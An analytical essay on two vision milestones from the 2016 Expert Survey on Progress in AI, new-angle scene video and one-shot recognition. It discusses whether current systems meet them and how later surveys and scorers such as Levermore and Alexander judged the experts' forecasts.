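Suppose someone films a walk through the living room and kitchen, passes a half-open bedroom door and never enters the bathroom. The new path starts in the kitchen and goes through the house in a different order.

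Where the new video shows surfaces that the first video also shows, it has to match them, with the sofa in the same place and the same books on the shelf. Tseng and colleagues score only the areas visible in both views because a "correct" answer is defined only there. Reconstruction is most useful for these areas, and small gaps are manageable. *ORCA* (2026), for example, describes a system that repairs them from existing scene data and uses generation only for larger unseen regions.

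Some recent results on interiors are good. *ENGRAM* (2026) reports 24.9 dB for a bathroom and 20.2 dB for a kitchen, where two older systems scored between 8 and 12 dB. The system started from a single picture, which is harder than starting from a video. But the virtual camera followed the original camera's path, so these examples don't test a very different path.

The first camera might film only the foot of a bed and a strip of green wallpaper through the bedroom door. The system has to invent the rest of the room, but the bed must continue from the visible part and the wallpaper must stay green. White walls would be a mistake, even if they looked realistic. A partly filmed room is a better test than one nobody filmed, because what the system invents has to fit the footage.

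The system has almost no evidence about the bathroom. It can put the room in a sensible place and give it a style that suits the house, but it can't determine the colour of the tiles.

The owner of a house would probably say that a new video with an invented bathroom doesn't show "the same scene". But a person who had watched the first video couldn't describe the bathroom either, and the task presumably wasn't meant to be impossible. A sensible compromise is to allow invention only for details that can't be determined from the first video, and to require that they fit everything in that video and stay the same when the camera returns.

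The example also doesn't require the system to show rooms that weren't filmed. The test is fairest, though still hard, when the first video covers every room. The new video can then take a very different path through the same rooms, and the system has to invent only the backs of furniture and some hidden corners.

### Early, late or not yet

One later scoring of the forecasts dates the milestone to 2021, which is reasonable. By March 2020, radiance fields could produce realistic new views of real scenes from phone photos, and video frames are also photos. By October, Zhang and Riegler's team had improved the results for cameras that circle an object in a large open scene. With a year's work, a well-funded lab might have turned these methods into a working system by 2021.

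The 2020 tests used held-back photos from the same captures as the training photos, so they mostly measured how well the method fills in views between known ones. A video shot along a very different path through the house would have had smears and holes behind the furniture, which radiance fields had no way to fill. The early date therefore fits the short label "video from a new direction" much better than the survey's own example.

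The argument for dating the milestone to 2025 or 2026 is that diffusion models supplied the missing part. TrajectoryCrafter could fill the gaps in a video shown from a new camera path, and SpatialCrafter could turn generated views into a 3D model. SceneAnything then built whole scenes from one video. The milestone may have been feasible somewhat before these publications, but probably not long before SceneAnything, which relied on AI agents from 2026.

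On a strict reading, the milestone is still unmet. The systems with the most realistic output tend to stay near the original camera path, and quality drops when they leave it. *SemanticNVS* (2026) reports that two earlier systems stopped following the requested path when the camera moved far from the input picture, and a third produced blurry, unrealistic views. SceneAnything can go farther, but its renders differ noticeably from the video even at the original camera positions. None of these studies tested the milestone directly by filming a house along two very different paths, giving a system one of the videos, and asking people whether its version of the other looks real and shows the same house.

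That is a strong case against saying that anyone has demonstrated the milestone. But given a year, a well-funded lab could combine a system like SceneAnything, which would provide the layout, with a video diffusion model, which would make the result look real. The milestone was probably feasible by late 2026 if the system is allowed to invent plausible details in places the camera missed, but it will never be feasible if those details, such as the bathroom tiles, have to match the real scene.

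## What researchers predicted and how the predictions have been scored

In 2016, the aggregate forecast reached 50% after 9.4 years for the one-shot milestone and after 11.6 years for the new-angle milestone, according to Grace and colleagues. Counted from mid-2016, the dates are late 2025 and early 2028. Patrick Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, lists the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing alone:

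| Chance of being feasible | One-shot milestone | New-angle milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 years (late 2020) | 5 years (mid-2021) |
| 50% | 8 years (mid-2024) | 10 years (mid-2026) |
| 90% | 20 years (mid-2036) | 20 years (mid-2036) |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) shows that the 2016 forecasts for the one-shot milestone differed greatly between the two question framings. The 17 people who gave years had a median of 8 years for a 50% chance. The other 15 gave probabilities for fixed periods, with medians of 25% within 10 years and 60% within 20. Linear interpolation between those medians gives a 50% chance after about 17 years, in 2033 instead of 2024. For the new-angle milestone, Levermore found the same forecast under both framings.

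Individual answers also varied widely. For a 50% chance of reaching the one-shot milestone, the middle half of the 17 answers ranged from 4 to 18 years. At least one person answered zero years even for a 90% chance, which implies they thought the task was already feasible in 2016. With so few answers, 4 to 18 years is also roughly the 95% confidence interval for the median, so another sample of researchers could have given a median of 2020 or 2034.

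### The later surveys

In late 2019, Zhang's team surveyed authors from the same two conferences, but asked when each task would be "achieved and made public". That is a harder test than feasibility, so a later date doesn't necessarily mean researchers had become more pessimistic. For the one-shot milestone, the median answers from 19 people were 4, 10 and 25 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The median answers from another 21 were a 5% chance within one year, 28% within five and 60% within ten. The team also wrote to the 2016 respondents, but only six of those who replied forecast this task. The survey didn't include the new-angle milestone.

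People who gave probabilities were slightly more optimistic here than people who gave years, the reverse of the usual pattern. The choice of periods may be part of the reason. Ten years was the shortest of the three periods in 2016 and the longest in 2019. Someone with only a vague opinion may spread their probabilities across whatever periods they are offered, which would give ten years a low probability in 2016 and a high one in 2019.

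The 2022 medians come from Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay comparing the first two ESPAI rounds. These are the dates at which the median respondent expected a 50% chance, with the grouping milestone for comparison:

| Survey | One-shot | New-angle | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2024 | 2026 | 2020 or 2021 |
| 2019 (achieved and made public) | 2029 | Not asked | 2024 |
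| 2022 | 2027 | 2027 | 2025 |

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues show the predicted date for each task only on a chart. Both vision milestones are among the 33 of 39 tasks that respondents gave at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its results were not yet available in July 2025.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues tested whether the forecasts had changed between these two rounds, using the 50% answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. They compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. The one-shot milestone moved 1.2 years nearer (p = 0.48) and the new-angle milestone 1.9 years nearer (p = 0.037). If opinion hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about 48% of the time for the first milestone and 4% for the second.

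These differences appear to be in years from the survey, because the team stored the answers that way. The rounds were about 14 months apart, so anyone who still expected the same date would have given an answer about 1.2 years shorter in 2023. On that reading, the expected date of the one-shot milestone did not change. The new-angle date moved about 0.7 years earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from one year later to two and a half years earlier.

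With 32 tasks tested, one or two should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Seven did, which suggests some general movement, but a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence about any particular task. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 probably doesn't explain the movement, because authors from the four added venues differed from the others by less than half a year on both vision milestones.

Grace and colleagues also report that predictions for 15 of 18 tasks moved later compared with 2016. Those 18 probably don't include either vision milestone, because the main chart in the 2017 paper showed exactly 18 of the 32 tasks and left out these two. Separately, the medians in the table moved later for both milestones.

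### Levermore's scoring

Levermore, who worked at the research organization Rethink Priorities, judged in February 2023 that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The 10 included the new-angle and grouping milestones but not the one-shot milestone.

Levermore counted only public results. He allowed one year between feasibility and publication because a lab may need up to a year to complete a feasible task. The survey was then about 6.5 years old, so he scored its forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

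The measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means met and 0 means unmet. Levermore didn't fit curves to the answers. He used the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed, or 10% if none had. At 5.5 years, both vision milestones were past their 10% dates but not their 50% dates, so each counted as a 10% forecast:

$$\text{one-shot (unmet): } (0.10 - 0)^2 = 0.01 \qquad \text{new-angle (met): } (0.10 - 1)^2 = 0.81$$

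Levermore acknowledges that rounding down in this way makes the respondents look more sceptical than they were. A gamma curve fitted to the new-angle medians gives a 16% probability at 5.5 years, for a score of 0.70. The same method gives the one-shot milestone a probability of about 23% and a score of 0.05.

The average score over all 32 tasks was 0.21. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31. Levermore also tested longer and shorter timelines. Multiplying the predicted time to every milestone by 1.5 gave 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 gave 0.29, both worse than the respondents' actual forecasts.

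Levermore's verdict that the new-angle milestone had been met accounts for about 12% of the total penalty. If he had judged it unmet, the average would have been 0.19. The verdict is questionable because his table calls the task "Generate video from a photograph", which a system could do by animating a single picture, without a 3D model or a new viewpoint. The label may just be careless shorthand, since his appendix has the full descriptions. But in February 2023 the milestone was met only on a lenient reading that accepted radiance fields as enough.

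### Alexander's dates

Alexander instead estimated the year in which AI first reached each milestone. The essay's three tables are inconsistent about the new-angle milestone. The table of 2016 forecasts gives the date as 2021, but the table of 2022 forecasts and the table of changes between the two sets of forecasts have a cross, meaning "not yet". The one-shot milestone has a cross in all three.

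This inconsistency affects the essay's argument. Alexander writes that the 2016 respondents had no consistent bias because they were too early on six milestones and too late on six. The six that arrived sooner than forecast would drop to four without the new-angle milestone and speech transcription, which also has a cross in the later tables. For the 2022 respondents, he counts nine milestones that arrived sooner than forecast, and neither of these two is among them.

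Both scorers consider the grouping milestone met, and Alexander dates it to 2021. In 2022, however, the median respondent expected it to be met in 2025. Alexander takes this as a sign that the experts hadn't noticed their own field had already met it.

A more charitable explanation is that a researcher could reasonably have thought in 2022 that grouping was still a few years off, since the question sets no error limit. In a June 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues counted only two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by the start of that year: winning at poker and beating professional testers at Atari games. They did not include grouping, though they accepted that some tasks might be feasible without anyone having tested them. Levermore and Alexander both marked the Atari task as unmet.

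### Scoring the two forecasts in December 2026

The 2016 survey is now 10.5 years old. With Levermore's one-year allowance, the relevant forecasts are those for 9.5 years. The table gives the Brier score for each possible verdict, first under his rule and then with a fitted gamma curve:

| | Forecast at 9.5 years | Score if met | Score if unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, Levermore's rule | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
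| One-shot, fitted curve | 59% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| New-angle, Levermore's rule | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| New-angle, fitted curve | 46% | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Levermore's rule makes the new-angle milestone's score depend on when it is judged, even though the forecast stays the same. The milestone's 50% date is ten years after the survey, so the rule still treats it as a 10% forecast, and a verdict of "met" scores 0.81. By mid-2027 the same verdict will score 0.25. The fitted curves avoid this jump and are the better guide.

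The one-year allowance suits a scorer who waits for public results. A scorer who judges feasibility directly should use the full 10.5 years. Levermore's rule then gives 50% for both milestones, so the score is 0.25 however the milestones are judged.

Such a scorer can also use the fixed-years answers, which Levermore set aside because none of their dates had arrived. The ten-year forecasts reached their date in mid-2026. For the one-shot milestone, the median of 25% scores 0.56 if the task was feasible by then and 0.06 if it wasn't. So if the milestone was feasible, the half of the sample that gave probabilities did badly, while the half that gave years did fairly well.

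Both milestones were probably feasible by late 2026, but nobody had demonstrated either one. Using the fitted curves, the average score for the pair is 0.23 if both count as met and about 0.28 if neither does. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The fitted forecasts are now close to 50%, so their score would be near 0.25 even if we knew for certain whether the milestones had been met.

### Do researchers just name a distance that sounds right?

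Alexander thought the 2016 forecasts looked impressive and the 2022 forecasts looked terrible. To explain both, he suggests that many respondents have no particular date in mind and choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not hopeless problem, and that the same number sounds right whenever they are asked. If the number is six, people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI achieves the task in 2023, the 2016 forecast will look much more accurate than the 2022 one, even though both came from the same reasoning.

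The surveys were six years apart, so the predicted date for a milestone would move six years later if respondents always predicted the same number of years ahead, and would not move if they had a fixed date in mind. The median shift over all the tasks was three years later. The date moved back three years for the one-shot milestone, one year for the new-angle milestone and four and a half years for the grouping milestone.

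But some slipping is reasonable. Suppose someone's answers for the new-angle milestone in 2016 were the medians of 5, 10 and 20 years. Their fitted curve gives a 20% chance that the task is feasible by 2022. If it isn't feasible by then, they have to drop that 20% and scale up the remaining 80%. Their new halfway point is where the old curve reaches 60%, about 11.5 years after the survey. Their date has slipped by a year and a half, without any inconsistency. The same calculation for all three milestones gives:

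| | Slip for a consistent forecaster (years) | Actual slip (years) |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | About 2 | 3 |
| New-angle | About 1.5 | 1 |
| Grouping | About 2.5 | 4.5 |

Only the grouping milestone's predicted date moved back much more than it should have. But the calculation is generous to the respondents, because it assumes that they learned nothing between 2016 and 2022 except that the task was still undone. CLIP and radiance fields appeared in those years and should have led them to predict earlier dates.

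The 2016 medians are also too uncertain to support much of an argument about individual tasks. The median for the grouping milestone comes from just ten people. For the one-shot milestone, the medians under the two framings differ by about nine years, three times the three-year slip that Alexander wants to explain. That difference fits the general idea that respondents lacked a firm date, but it also means that the slip could easily be noise.

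The 2022 numbers are better support for Alexander. Of the 32 medians, 16 are exactly five years away and another six are exactly ten. They include translating like a fluent amateur, folding laundry, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and both vision milestones. Researchers who had thought carefully about each of these tasks are unlikely to have ended up with the same number. The round numbers also make the slips look more informative than they are. The one-shot milestone went from 8 years away to 5 and the new-angle milestone from 10 to 5, so much of the difference between their slips comes from where each started.

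The change from 2022 to 2023 is another test, with more respondents. Forecasts should have stayed the same if people always predict a milestone the same number of years away, and fallen by about 1.2 years if they have a fixed date in mind. The grouping forecast fell by 0.2 years, which looks more like the first pattern, and the one-shot forecast fell by 1.2 years, which looks like the second, but both confidence intervals are wide enough to include either. The new-angle forecast fell by 1.9 years, with an interval of 0.15 to 3.65, so the first pattern fits it poorly.

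### Tasks that were already done

The survey team complicated all of this by keeping every 2016 task on the list. Respondents who thought a task had already been achieved might see it on a list of future achievements and conclude that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander answers this objection with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the 2022 survey closed. The judges he relied on ruled that it met five more milestones. Those tasks had not yet been achieved when respondents saw them, yet the median forecasts ranged from four to ten years.

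That is a good reply for tasks involving language, but none of the five involved vision. The objection could still explain the late dates for the grouping milestone and, if 2021 was the right year, the new-angle milestone. It can't explain the one-shot forecast, because neither scorer thought AI had reached that milestone by 2022.

In the version of their paper published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues concede that the disagreement among respondents and the framing effects are both signs that these experts are not accurate forecasters across the whole range of questions. They argue that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. This argument is more convincing for 2023 than for 2016, when far fewer people forecast each task. Averaging also only helps with errors that differ from person to person. If most people say "five years" out of habit, a larger sample won't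 correct the error.
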